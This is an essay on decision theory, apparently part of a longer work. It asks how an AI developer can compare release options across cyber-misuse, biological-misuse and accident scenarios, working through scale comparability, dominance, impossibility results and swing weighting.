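We can check whether one option dominates another without judging how scenarios compare, but a sum with fixed weights requires an exact comparison. Amartya Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists adding up different people's welfare had assumed either full comparability or none, although people often make judgements that fall in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example of the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less than the other Romans lost in total, even if we can't match his utility scale to theirs exactly.

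In Sen's model, as Pivato describes it, social welfare is a weighted sum, but we know only that the weights belong to a certain set. This set is a convex cone, which means it contains every positive multiple of any list of weights in it and the sum of any two such lists. One outcome ranks above another when its sum is higher under all the weights in the set. This usually leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, but fewer than the Pareto rule, which is economists' name for dominance when the columns represent people.

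We can apply this to scenarios by assuming that a point in one scenario counts for at most $k$ times as much as a point in another. If $k = 1$, the scenarios already share a common scale. If $k$ has no limit, we can rank options only by dominance.

Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can set the smallest weight to 1 and let the others lie anywhere from 1 to $k$. To check whether $A$ stays ahead of $B$, we try the weights that are least favourable to $A$, with 1 wherever $A$ leads and $k$ wherever it trails. If $A$'s leads add up to $G$ points and its shortfalls to $L$, the difference between the weighted sums is $G - kL$. So $A$ ranks above $B$ as long as

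$$k \le \frac{G}{L}.$$

For example, hold scores 60 and 70 points higher than open weights in two scenarios and 30 points lower in the third, so the limit is 130/30, or 13/3. The same calculation gives the limits for the other pairs.

| Ranking | Leads | Shortfalls | Holds if $k$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold above open weights | 60 + 70 = 130 | 30 | 13/3 (about 4.33) |
| Trusted access above hold | 40 + 15 = 55 | 45 | 11/9 (about 1.22) |
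| Trusted access above general API | 40 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 8/7 (about 1.14) |
| General API above hold | 60 | 25 + 30 = 55 | 12/11 (about 1.09) |

Anyone who thinks the scales match to within a factor of four can therefore rank open weights last. Ranking trusted access first requires a much closer match, with no scenario's points worth over about 14% more than another's. A complete ranking requires the scales to match to within about 9%.

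The scores are hardly that accurate. Trusted access could score as low as 65 under cyber misuse, depending on the utility assigned to a contained outage. Its leads and shortfalls against the general API would then both be 40 points, and no $k$ above 1 would rank one above the other. Trusted access would still score higher than open weights in every scenario.

A small $k$ is also harder to defend for scenarios than for people. Nero and the other Romans all existed, but a scenario may never happen, so its weight has to reflect how seriously to take it as well as how much its outcomes matter. Suppose experts put the chance of an attempted biological attack at 1% to 10%. The ratio of two weights can run from $1/k$ to $k$, so covering that tenfold range requires $k^2$ to be at least 10, or $k$ to be at least about 3.2. The developer could then still rank hold above open weights, but could not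 rank any other pair in the table.

A developer also can't choose $k$ without looking at the lists of consequences. On scales from 0 to 100, a $k$ of 2 means that moving from the worst to the best consequence matters at most twice as much in one scenario as in another. Suppose the accident analysts again add a catastrophe that none of the options could cause, which halves all the gaps in their column. Trusted access still leads hold by 40 and 15 points but now trails by only 22.5 on accidents, so the limit for that pair doubles from 11/9 to 22/9. A developer that kept $k$ at 2 would now rank trusted access above hold, although its opinion of both hadn't changed. To stay consistent, it would have to count each new accident point twice as much as an old one.

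Judging which scenario's points count for more can be more useful than a small $k$. Suppose the developer is sure only that a biological point counts for at least as much as a cyber point or an accident point. Trusted access then ranks above the general API, because its 40-point biological lead outweighs its shortfalls of 20 and 15 points in the other two scenarios. Hold also ranks above open weights, because its 60 biological points outweigh its 30-point cyber shortfall. Hold remains unranked against both trusted access and the general API. The weights are of the same kind as in Sen's model, but this developer doesn't need to say how much more a biological point counts.

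*Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby 1975) lets each person's relative importance vary with the outcomes being compared, so that people who feel strongly about a particular choice have more say in it. For scenarios, this might mean giving the accident scenario more weight when comparing hold with open weights (70 accident points apart) than when comparing the general API with trusted access (15 apart). But Blackorby measures strength of feeling relative to a norm, and someone would have to choose that norm for each scenario.

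A sceptic could object that even a loose limit such as $k = 4$ assumes too much, particularly if the developer's values would change after a biological attack. Pivato's partial answer is that people already choose between future selves whose desires may differ from their present ones when they save money, start an education or decide against an addictive drug. He thinks this shows that people can compare well-being across different minds, at least roughly. The economist Lionel Robbins had complained that comparisons between people are value judgements with no scientific content. This is less of a problem for a developer, which has to make value judgements to choose any option.

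How much an incomplete ranking helps depends on which pairs of options it leaves unranked. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that requiring a complete ranking is often too demanding in practice, and that a partial ordering can lead to practical solutions in a pandemic even when people disagree about how much inequality matters. In the developer's case, rough agreement rules out open weights but doesn't settle the choice among the other three options.

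### When the choice changes the odds

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong if the choice affects which scenario occurs. Michael Titelbaum's draft textbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich, in which a student decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

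A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it has only two options, and their scores are on one common scale.

| Option | Attack | No attack | Chance of attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Hold | 10 | 90 | 0.05 | 86 |

Release is 10 points better if an attack comes, perhaps because defenders have the system too, and 10 points better if none comes. It dominates hold. But an attack is ten times as likely after release, and the expected utilities are

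$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 100 = 60 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 90 = 86.$$

An attack lowers the score by 80 points under either option, so release's 10-point advantage outweighs the added risk only if release raises the chance of an attack by less than 10/80, or 12.5 percentage points. Here it raises the chance by 45 percentage points. The threshold comes from subtracting a score in one column from a score in the other, which makes sense only if the columns share a scale. So if an option can change how likely a scenario is, the developer may need a common scale even to decide whether to trust dominance.

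Sometimes it is enough to know which option makes attacks more likely, without knowing by how much. Suppose selling access through an API does better than publishing the weights in every scenario. If publishing the weights would also attract more attackers, and attacks make the outcome worse under either option, the API's advantage grows. The dominance argument can fail when the option that does better in every scenario also makes the bad scenarios more likely.

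Savage's theory avoids the problem by requiring that states not depend on the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this requirement and replaced the probability of each state with its probability given the act, as in the table above. In one of his examples, a country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and its rival will copy its choice. Disarming is 50 points better both in war and in peace. But someone who believes in deterrence may put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if both disarm. Arming then has the higher expected utility, at −10 compared with −30 for disarming.

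Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence matters. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, distinguishes probabilistic independence, where learning the act would not change the probability of the state, from causal independence, where the act has no influence on the state. Suppose developers mostly hold systems back in years when criminals are unusually active. Holding back would then be correlated with attacks even if it had never provoked any. Causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, replaces the ordinary conditional probability with a causal one, so this correlation gives a developer no reason to release. The two approaches agree in the release example because releasing the system causes the extra attacks.

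### Describing the threat from outside

The developer can often restore independence by describing the threat differently. Suppose the 50% and 5% chances of attack arise because there is a 50% chance that capable attackers are looking for an opportunity, whatever the developer does. If they are, they will certainly attack after a release, but there is only a 10% chance that they will be able to if the developer holds. Without such attackers, there is no attack. Hold's score when attackers are looking is then $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 90 = 82$.

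| Option | Attackers looking (0.5) | No such attackers (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Hold | 82 | 90 | 86 |

The expected utilities are the same as before, but release no longer dominates. It is 62 points worse if attackers are looking and 10 points better if they are not. The first table didn't show this because it counted the attack as part of the scenario, even though the attack was partly a result of the option.

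This is the practical reason scenarios must describe outside forces. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a developing country deciding whether to introduce genetically modified crops, whose genes might spread to other plants. In two of their four scenarios the crops "cause genetic changes in other vegetation", which sounds impossible if nobody plants them. Stewart and colleagues explain that the phrase refers to the crops' propensity to spread their genes, which is the same whatever the government decides. Actual damage to the land depends on the policy, so it belongs among the consequences.

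Likewise, a threat scenario should say who is trying to do what, and with which resources. A cyber scenario might begin with several criminal groups that have experienced programmers and a year's funding, and intend to break into hospital networks with the best tools they can find. It should not say that they use the developer's system, because they couldn't under hold. The analysis of each option should cover whether they get the system, what else they use and how many hospitals they reach. To check a scenario, an analyst can ask whether its opening description would be just as likely if the developer chose differently.

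Some descriptions fail this check even when they mention only outsiders. Publishing the weights might tempt people who would otherwise never have considered an attack, so the number of groups trying depends on the option. The analysts could instead fix the number of people who *would* try if the tools were good enough. This works for a year or so, but over ten years an option may change who learns the relevant skills. Hidden faults have a similar problem. A fault already in the trained system is there under all four options, but the less restricted version for trusted access may need further training, which could add a new fault or remove the old one.

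Jeffrey worried that people might sometimes be unable to find any states that are independent of their acts. An AI developer will probably have this problem with competitors, since rivals may be much more likely to release similar systems within months if the developer releases first. If the analysts can agree on how probable that reaction is under each option, they can treat it as a consequence of the option instead of as part of the scenario. If they can't agree, they may want to fix the reaction in a separate scenario, as they would any other disputed matter. The rankings within that scenario would still be informative, but an option that ranked higher in every scenario could be the one that provoked the rivals to release.

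## Why the usual rules for combining scenarios depend on the scales

Even when the developer's choice doesn't affect how likely each scenario is, dominance rules out only open weights. To choose among the general API, trusted access and hold, the developer might try one of the standard rules for decisions without agreed probabilities.

Under the *equally weighted sum*, the developer adds up each option's scores and takes the option with the highest total. Under *maximin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the developer takes the option whose lowest score is highest. This is the consumer group's cautious rule from the nuclear example, applied to utilities instead of losses. Under *minimax regret*, Savage's proposal, the developer takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is the number of points by which it falls short of the best option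 in that scenario. Trusted access, for example, is 20 points behind the general API under cyber misuse, comes first under biological misuse, and is 45 points behind hold under accident, so its largest regret is 45.

| Option | Sum | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 85 | 5 | 75 |
| General API | 190 | 40 | 40 |
| Trusted access | 195 | 45 | 45 |
| Hold | 185 | 30 | 60 |

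Trusted access wins on the sum and on maximin, and the general API wins on regret.

### Changing the winner without changing a preference

If the cyber analysts double every number in their column, the general API's total rises to 280, ahead of trusted access at 265 and hold at 215. If the accident analysts double theirs instead, hold comes first with 275, ahead of the general API at 250 and trusted access at 240.

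Adding a constant to one scenario's scores is enough to change which option maximin picks, as in the nuclear example. The general API's lowest score is 40, under biological misuse. Adding 50 to every score in that column raises the API's lowest score to 60, under accident, while trusted access's lowest score is still 45. Adding 60 to the cyber column instead raises hold's lowest score from 30 to 65, which is higher than the lowest score of either other option.

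When options are ranked by their largest regret, halving the accident column cuts the largest regret of trusted access from 45 to 22.5, and trusted access ranks first. Dividing the cyber column by four cuts the largest regret of hold from 60 to 15, and hold ranks first.

| Rule | Original table | After one rescaling | After a different rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Trusted access | General API (cyber doubled) | Hold (accident doubled) |
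| Maximin | Trusted access | General API (biological plus 50) | Hold (cyber plus 60) |
| Minimax regret | General API | Trusted access (accident halved) | Hold (cyber divided by four) |

Every change here is a permitted rescaling of a single column. Open weights never wins, because the general API dominates it. But a developer that had already chosen any of the other three options could find a respectable rule and a permitted scale to support it.

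### Adding a constant to one column

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a compromise between maximin and its optimistic opposite. His rule scores an option by

$$\alpha \times \text{highest score} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{lowest score},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how optimistic the decision maker is. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz set it out in short notes for the Cowles Commission in 1951 and credited his axioms to a discussion paper by Chernoff.

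With $\alpha = 1/2$, the general API wins with 65 points, ahead of trusted access (62.5) and hold (60). Adding 50 to every score in the biological column makes trusted access the winner, and adding 50 to every score in the accident column makes hold the winner. With $\alpha = 1$, the general API and hold tie because the rule treats the API's 90 under cyber misuse as equal to hold's 90 under accident, although nobody has compared those two scores.

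*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1954) sorts these rules by the general conditions they meet. In its setup, the decision maker picks a row of a table and nature, which has no stake in the result, picks a column. One condition, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance, is that adding a constant to every entry in one column should not change the choice. The rationale is that a bonus or penalty you receive whatever you choose gives you no reason to choose differently.

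The sum meets this condition because every total rises by the same amount. Minimax regret also meets it, because the best score in the column rises with the others and the shortfalls do not change. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule fail it, as shown above.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. It violates row adjunction, the condition that adding a new row should not change the order of the existing ones. Suppose someone suggests giving the system only to public-health laboratories, and the analysts score this option at 10, 95 and 10. The option is poor, with a largest regret of 80. But it raises the best biological score from 80 to 95, so the general API's largest regret grows from 40 to 55, while that of trusted access remains 45. The developer would now switch from the general API to trusted access because of an option it does not intend to adopt.

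All four rules meet the condition that TU Delft calls linearity, which means their rankings stay the same if we multiply the whole table by one positive number or add one constant to every entry. That is enough in a game against nature, because every entry is a utility of the same person on the same scale. But each column of a scenario table may need its own multiplier and constant, and rescaling the columns separately can change the ranking under any of the four rules.

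### The Arrow–Sen theorem

A theorem from the study of voting limits what we can hope for from a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining people's rankings of alternatives into one ranking for society meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if people supply utilities instead of rankings, as long as nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how researchers have since replaced the people with other things, including design criteria in engineering and the virtues of scientific theories.

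Here we put scenarios in their place. A rule takes a table of utilities and returns an overall ranking of the options. These are the conditions:

- *Every table.* The rule gives an answer for any table of numbers with these options and scenarios.
- *Ordering.* The answer is complete (for any two options, one is better or they are equally good) and transitive.
- *Strict dominance.* An option that scores higher than another in every scenario ranks above it.
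- *Independence.* If two tables contain the same scores for A and the same scores for B, the rule ranks A against B in the same way in both, whatever the other options score.
- *Separate rescaling.* Rescaling any column on its own leaves the overall ranking unchanged.
- *No deciding scenario.* No scenario is such that, in every table, whichever of two options scores higher in that scenario also ranks higher overall.

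No rule can meet all six conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of scenarios greater than one. If a rule meets every condition except the one against a single scenario dictating the ranking, then one scenario decides the order of any two options whose scores differ in that scenario.

The proof first shows that the sizes of the gaps between scores cannot affect the overall comparison. Under independence, we can compare the general API with trusted access using only their own scores, which are 90 and 70 under cyber misuse. Multiplying the column by 0.05 and adding 46.5 changes them to 51 and 50. We could turn them into any other pair of numbers in the same order, and do the same in the other columns, so the comparison can depend only on which option scores higher in each scenario. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains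 why careful measurement does not help. We can tell whether a gap of 20 points is large only by comparing it with a gap involving a third option in the same column, and independence rules out using a third option.

Next, suppose that in some table hold ranks above trusted access although hold scores higher only under accident. Then the accident scenario alone determines the whole ranking. Take a table in which the accident order is hold, trusted access, open weights. In the other two scenarios trusted access comes first, and hold and open weights follow in either order. Hold still ranks above trusted access, because it again scores higher only under accident. Trusted access ranks above open weights, because it scores higher in every scenario. By transitivity hold ranks above open weights, although we assumed nothing about how those two compare outside the accident scenario. Similar chains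 through other options cover every pair. The argument also applies to a group of scenarios that together prevail against the rest.

We still need to find a scenario that prevails alone. We leave out open weights and change the biological column to match the cyber order: general API, trusted access, hold. The accident order is still hold, general API, trusted access. The general API ranks above trusted access in every scenario, so it also does in the combined ranking. If the combined ranking puts hold above trusted access, accident has prevailed alone and is the scenario we need. Otherwise, trusted access ranks at least as high as hold, so the general API ranks above hold. Cyber and biological misuse have then prevailed together, and they settle every comparison on which they agree.

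We now restore the original biological column. Trusted access scores higher than hold under both cyber and biological misuse, so it ranks above hold. If the general API also ranks above hold, the ranking of that pair follows cyber misuse alone, because hold scores higher in the other two scenarios. Otherwise, hold ranks at least as high as the general API, so trusted access ranks above the general API, even though it scores higher only under biological misuse. In either case, a single scenario determines how two of the options rank. With more scenarios, we keep splitting the group that determines the ranking until only one scenario is left.

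### One table or every possible table

A developer may reply that it has only one table and does not care what a rule would do with others. Arrow wanted a procedure that people could adopt before anyone knew their preferences, whereas the developer's analysts have already filled in the columns.

The reply has some force. In a single table, the overall ranking might match the biological column exactly for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aanund Hylland's remark that a "dictator" in this setting may be someone who "simply turns out to be on the winning side on all issues". It also reports Susan Hurley's argument that moral criteria, unlike voters, cannot change how they rank given alternatives, so a method for weighing them need not handle every combination of rankings. Scenario columns are less fixed. New evidence about laboratory skills could reorder the biological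 column, and analysts will in any case vary doubtful scores to see how the overall ranking changes. The rule therefore needs to handle a range of similar tables, but far from all possible ones.

Parks and, independently, Kemp and Ng published versions of the theorem for a single table in 1976. Independence compares different tables, so it has no effect when there is only one, and a condition called neutrality replaces it. Neutrality requires that if A beats B in exactly the scenarios in which C beats D, and loses to B in exactly the scenarios in which C loses to D, the overall verdict on A and B must match the verdict on C and D.

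Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a short proof for two people, assuming that they agree about one pair among three alternatives and disagree about the other two pairs. This assumption is not enough for three people, because in one of their examples majority voting meets all the conditions. For larger groups they assume more varied preferences and a stronger kind of neutrality, under which extra support can never hurt. In terms of scenarios, if A ranks above B, then C must rank above D whenever C beats D in at least the scenarios where A beats B and loses to D only where A loses to B.

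The developer's own table is varied enough for the argument to apply. The general API beats trusted access in two of the three scenarios, trusted access beats hold in two, and hold beats the general API in two, so majority voting produces a cycle. A complete and transitive ranking must therefore either make all three options equally good or go against one of these majorities. Making them equally good fails because hold beats both the general API and open weights in the same two scenarios and loses to both in the third. Neutrality would then make hold equal to open weights as well, so the general API would equal open weights, which it dominates. Going against a majority means that one scenario outweighs the other two. By the stronger neutrality condition, that scenario then prevails for every pair of options, so the overall ranking must match its column.

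The single-table theorem applies to the developer if the developer accepts neutrality, but the developer probably should not accept it. Hold trails the general API by 60 cyber points and leads it by 25 biological points and 30 accident points. It trails open weights by only 30 cyber points and leads them by 60 biological points and 70 accident points. Hold therefore does better against open weights than against the general API in every scenario, and we can see this without comparing points across scenarios. A sensible developer might well rank the general API first, hold second and open weights last. Neutrality rules this out because it makes the ranking depend on which scenarios favor each option, not on the size of the gaps.

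Paul Samuelson made a similar complaint using a box of 100 chocolates and two hungry people. Many observers would take one chocolate from a person who had all 100 and give it to the other. Neutrality would then commit them to handing over the whole box, because the same person gains and the same person loses in any larger transfer. Feldman and Serrano answer that the observers could call all the divisions equally good, and that majority voting, which nobody dismisses lightly, is also neutral. That is a fair defence of neutrality for ballots, which record only an order, but the developer has put effort into obtaining utilities.

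### Scenarios are not people

Arrow's conditions are appealing partly because they seem fair, and it is doubtful how much of that appeal carries over to threat scenarios, since a scenario, unlike a citizen, isn't wronged when its ranking never counts. A developer can still have a prudential reason not to let one scenario decide the overall ranking, because the slightest improvement in that scenario would then outweigh any loss in the others, even the ruin of the company. A developer that also had its options assessed under the other two scenarios probably doesn't accept that trade-off.

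Equal treatment is even harder to justify for scenarios. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, define anonymity as the requirement that swapping people's utilities leaves an outcome exactly as good. This makes sense as impartiality between people, but applied to scenarios it would mean that a score of 90 in a far-fetched scenario and 30 in a likely one is as good as the reverse. Without the appeal to impartiality, equal weights in the sum are a judgement about likelihood and importance, as any other weights would be, even if a developer chooses them to avoid taking sides.

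The moral argument for maximin is also about people. We may owe something special to whoever is worst off, because that person has to live with the result and other people's comfort doesn't compensate them. But different scenarios mostly involve the same people facing different events, so the people in a bad scenario aren't a separate group with a claim against the people in a good one. Someone who uses maximin across scenarios therefore needs to defend it as caution, which doesn't explain why only the worst case should count.

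Strict dominance still applies when we combine scenarios instead of people's preferences, but for a different reason. We accept it for people out of respect for what everyone wants, and for scenarios because the dominant option is better whatever happens. The second reason is safe only if the choice of option does not change how likely each scenario is.

### Ways out

Another reason the demand for an answer to every table may be too strong is that the options often have a natural order. From most to least open, the developer's options are open weights, general API, trusted access and hold. In that order, the cyber scores peak at the general API and the biological scores peak at trusted access. The accident scores run 20, 60, 45, 90, with a dip at trusted access. If trusted access scored 75 there instead, every column would have a single peak. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting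 then never cycles if the number of voters is odd, and that the middle peak wins. Here trusted access would win, and no common scale would be needed. The dip exists only because of an assumption about where vetted organisations install the system, so that assumption would be worth checking. Even then, somebody would have to justify weighting the scenarios equally by giving each one vote.

A developer could also give up completeness. The proof infers "trusted access is at least as good as hold" from "hold does not rank above trusted access", and that inference fails if the pair is unranked. Ranking options by dominance alone meets all the other conditions. But the developer can't treat unranked options as equal, because hold would then equal both the general API and open weights, although one of those dominates the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Allan Gibbard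 on rankings that allow this kind of equality. If they meet Arrow's other requirements, they always give each member of some group of people a veto. In the developer's case, every scenario would have a veto.

Without independence, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available, so each scenario's scores can be scaled relative to the full set of options. Rank counting and rescaling each scenario's scores to a standard range both do this, and neither needs a common utility scale. Minimax regret also violates independence, but it still requires differences in utility to be comparable across scenarios.

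The developer could instead let one scenario decide the ranking and use the others only to break ties. If biological misuse is the deciding scenario, the ranking is trusted access, hold, general API, open weights, and no rescaling changes it. However, an option scoring 81 under biological misuse and 0 in the other two scenarios would rank first.

The remaining possibility is to add information about how the columns compare. Roberts sets out which rules different amounts of this information allow. If we can compare only levels, such as whether 40 in one column is worse than 45 in another, treating all columns alike and adding a mild requirement of equity leads to maximin. If we can compare only gaps, the rules that meet the other conditions are weighted sums, apart from how they break ties (d'Aspremont and Gevers 1976).

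Having both kinds of comparison allows more rules but still restricts them. Suppose a developer considers scores of 10 and 10 in two scenarios exactly as good as 8 and 14. Roberts points out that if the common scale has no natural zero or unit, the developer must also consider 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, exactly as good as 10 and 10. The developer therefore cannot become more averse to uneven results as they grow more uneven.

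Adding a constant to one scenario's scale doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, so a developer with three scenarios needs only two exchange rates: how many cyber points a biological point is worth, and how many cyber points an accident point is worth.

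## Building a common scale across scenarios

French finds these exchange rates by looking for two consequences, one better than the other, that could follow in any of the scenarios. The developer has to judge each one equally good whichever scenario it occurs in. Analysts then rescale the columns so that each consequence has the same score in every scenario. Two fixed points determine a rescaling completely, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

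### Two anchors

Suppose the developer picks normal service and a loss of a billion dollars. Normal service is the best consequence on all three lists (under cyber misuse, it follows a failed attack), so it already scores 100 on each.

The scores for a billion-dollar loss come from the wheel. Under cyber misuse, the developer is indifferent between taking the loss for certain and a gamble with equal chances of normal service and a widespread outage, so the loss scores 50. Under biological misuse, the bad outcome of the gamble is an epidemic. The developer would accept at most a 10% risk of an epidemic to avoid the loss, so the loss scores 90. Under accident, the loss scores 75.

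We can leave the cyber scale as it is and convert the others. The drop from normal service to the loss is 50 cyber points, 10 biological points or 25 accident points, so a biological point is worth five cyber points and an accident point is worth two. Keeping normal service at 100 gives

$$u'_{\text{bio}} = 5u - 400, \qquad u'_{\text{accident}} = 2u - 100.$$

| Option | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Accident | Sum | Lowest score | Largest regret |
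|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 60 | −375 | −60 | −375 | −375 | 375 |
| General API | 90 | −200 | 20 | −90 | −200 | 200 |
| Trusted access | 70 | 0 | −10 | 60 | −10 | 90 |
| Hold | 30 | −75 | 80 | 35 | −75 | 75 |

A negative score means only that the option is worse than a widespread outage, which scores zero on the cyber scale. The epidemic now scores −400, which is five times as far below normal service as the outage is.

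Trusted access ranks first on the sum and on maximin, and hold ranks first on minimax regret. Nobody can now rescale a single column to change these results, because the anchors would no longer match across columns. But the developer still has to choose a rule and decide how much weight to give each scenario. The sum above weights all three equally. If accident counted one and a half times as much as the others, hold would beat trusted access by 75 to 55. If cyber misuse counted twice as much as accident and ten times as much as biological misuse, the general API would come first.

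The result also depends heavily on the score of 90. If the billion-dollar loss scored below 85 on the biological scale, a biological point would be worth less than 3⅓ cyber points and hold would have the highest sum. If the loss scored 95, a biological point would be worth ten cyber points instead of five. The anchors are only ten points apart on that scale, so a small error in that distance causes a large error in the exchange rate. A worse loss would make a better anchor, as long as the developer could still judge it equally bad in every scenario.

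A third consequence can serve as a check. Suppose the developer also considers a loss of half a billion dollars equally bad in every scenario, and it scores 80 on the cyber scale. It should score 96 on the biological scale and 90 on the accident scale. If the biologists give it 93, which converts to 65 on the cyber scale, either one of the scores is wrong or one of the three consequences is not equally good in every scenario.

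The wheel can't test the judgement that an anchor has the same value in every scenario. A developer might survive losing a billion dollars in two of the scenarios but be ruined by it in the third, where its own fault had already driven customers away. The method therefore still requires comparisons between scenarios, but it replaces a hard one, between an epidemic and a widespread outage, with two that may be easier. For each, the developer only has to judge whether something familiar is as good in one set of circumstances as in another. One anchor would not be enough, because the values in each column could still be spread out or compressed around it.

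### Weighing improvements directly

Analysts who can't find anchors may ask about the sizes of improvements instead. In swing weighting, the decision maker imagines everything at its worst level, picks the most valuable single change, or swing, from worst to best, and rates the other swings relative to that one. The developer might say that the swing from an epidemic to normal service matters five times as much as the swing from a widespread outage to normal service. With a weight of 2 for the accident swing, this gives the same ranking as the sum in the table above.

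Stewart and colleagues use swing weights for their pairings of a criterion with a scenario, such as revenue under cyber misuse, and call each pairing a metacriterion. If $v_{ijr}$ is the score of option $i$ on criterion $j$ in scenario $r$, and $w_{jr}$ is the weight of the swing on that metacriterion, the option's overall value is

$$V_i = \sum_j \sum_r w_{jr}\, v_{ijr}.$$

The sum is justified only if the metacriteria are preferentially independent, meaning that how the decision maker trades some of them against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest.

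A small example shows why they do this. It has two options, two scenarios and two criteria, which we can read as the interests of customers and of outside researchers. Every result is either good (1) or bad (0).

| Option | Scenario 1, customers | Scenario 1, researchers | Scenario 2, customers | Scenario 2, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Option A treats the two groups alike in either scenario, which appeals to someone who cares about equity. Because Option B always satisfies exactly one group, it appeals to someone who dislikes risk and accepts one group's gain as making up for the other's loss. Stewart and colleagues think a rational person could prefer either option, and that a method should not rule out either one before anyone has stated a preference.

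Goodwin and Wright's procedure, which uses one value function for all scenarios, comes close to doing so. If the two groups have equal weight, A scores 0 in one scenario and 1 in the other, while B scores ½ in both. These scores no longer show which group gains, and a manager looking for a strategy that holds up in every scenario will pick B.

With metacriteria, the researchers' results cancel because they are the same under both options. Option A is better if the customers' swing has more weight in scenario 2, where the researchers also do well, than in scenario 1, where they do badly. Someone concerned with equity will give the swing more weight in scenario 2, while someone who wants one group's gain to offset the other's loss will give it less. The analyst has to ask which weight is larger, which makes the value judgement explicit.

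The example is simpler than most real decisions because the scenario alone determines how the researchers fare. If the choice of option could also affect the researchers, someone concerned with equity would want the customers' weight to depend on how the researchers fared. Preferential independence would then fail, and the sum would misrepresent that person's values.

### Two orders of questions

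Even a modest study has too many metacriteria for anyone to compare all the swings at once. Stewart and colleagues suggest two ways to divide the work. Analysts can compare the criteria inside each scenario, then link the scenarios by comparing the swings of one or two important criteria across them. Or they can compare each criterion's swings across all the scenarios, then link the criteria by comparing their swings inside one or two scenarios.

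They demonstrate the latter on their imaginary decision about genetically modified crops. The government can keep its current crops, plant modified varieties, or switch to hardier crops that yield less in the present climate. The four scenarios combine two patterns of rainfall with the question of whether modified genes spread to other plants. For each criterion, an imaginary decision maker rates the swing between the worst and best policies, giving 10 to the scenario where it matters most:

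| Criterion | Rain unchanged, no spread | Rain unchanged, spread | Less rain, no spread | Less rain, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Food production | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Loss of land | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |

She then compares the three criteria within the last scenario and rates cost at 6, food at 10 and land at 8. These answers fix all twelve weights. For example, to compare the weight of food in the scenario where rain is unchanged and genes spread to the weight of land in the last scenario, the analyst multiplies 8/6 by 10/8 and gets a ratio of about 1.67. Stewart and colleagues add up the weighted scores and rank the modified crops first with 57.5, followed by the current crops with 51.4 and the hardier crops with 47.2.

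Chaining ratios requires fewer questions, but it gives some answers a lot of influence. If the decision maker had rated food at 8.5 instead of 10 in the last scenario, the food weights in all four scenarios would have shrunk by 15% relative to the other weights, and the current crops would have ranked first. Stewart and colleagues say that a real study would need extensive sensitivity analysis.

They have no firm view on which order is better and leave the matter to future experiments. The AI developer has a practical reason to start within scenarios, because it will still have a usable ranking for each one if nobody can then answer the questions that link them. Starting across scenarios lets people compare like with like, such as revenue with revenue, but they have to answer the most uncertain questions before any scenario has a ranking.

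### How much has to stay the same

All these methods make assumptions about what keeps its value from one scenario to the next. Using Goodwin and Wright's single value function means assuming that every consequence does, so every consequence is an anchor. This is the strongest assumption, and it is easy to make by accident, because copying a column of weights into the next spreadsheet doesn't feel like making an assumption.

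Montibeller and colleagues let the weights differ between scenarios and assumed no anchors. French's method lies between the two approaches and needs only two anchors. Even a government whose trade-offs change between a boom and a recession might consider each of two particular outcomes as good in one as in the other.

The metacriteria method does not require any consequence to keep its value, because the decision maker states the ratios between scenarios directly. Stewart and colleagues also mention Schroeder and Lambert's proposal to set each scenario's weights by asking how it differs from a base scenario in which things go as planned. They are not convinced, partly because a well-constructed set of scenarios may not contain an obvious base.

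### What a scenario weight means

In the crop example, the weights under each scenario add up to about 25%, 29%, 21% and 26% of the total. These shares sum to 100% only because Stewart and colleagues divided every weight by the total. They are not probabilities, since nobody asked the decision maker how likely a drought was. The weight on land differs tenfold between two of the scenarios because she cares far more about the gap between the best and worst policies for land in one than in the other.

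When scenarios overlap or leave out possible futures, their weights cannot be probabilities. Stewart (1997) argued in *Scenario Analysis and Multicriteria Decision Making* against averaging over such scenarios as though they were chance events. He proposed including them in the hierarchy of objectives, the structured list of what the decision maker wants to achieve. Doing well in a drought, for example, then becomes an aim alongside keeping costs down.

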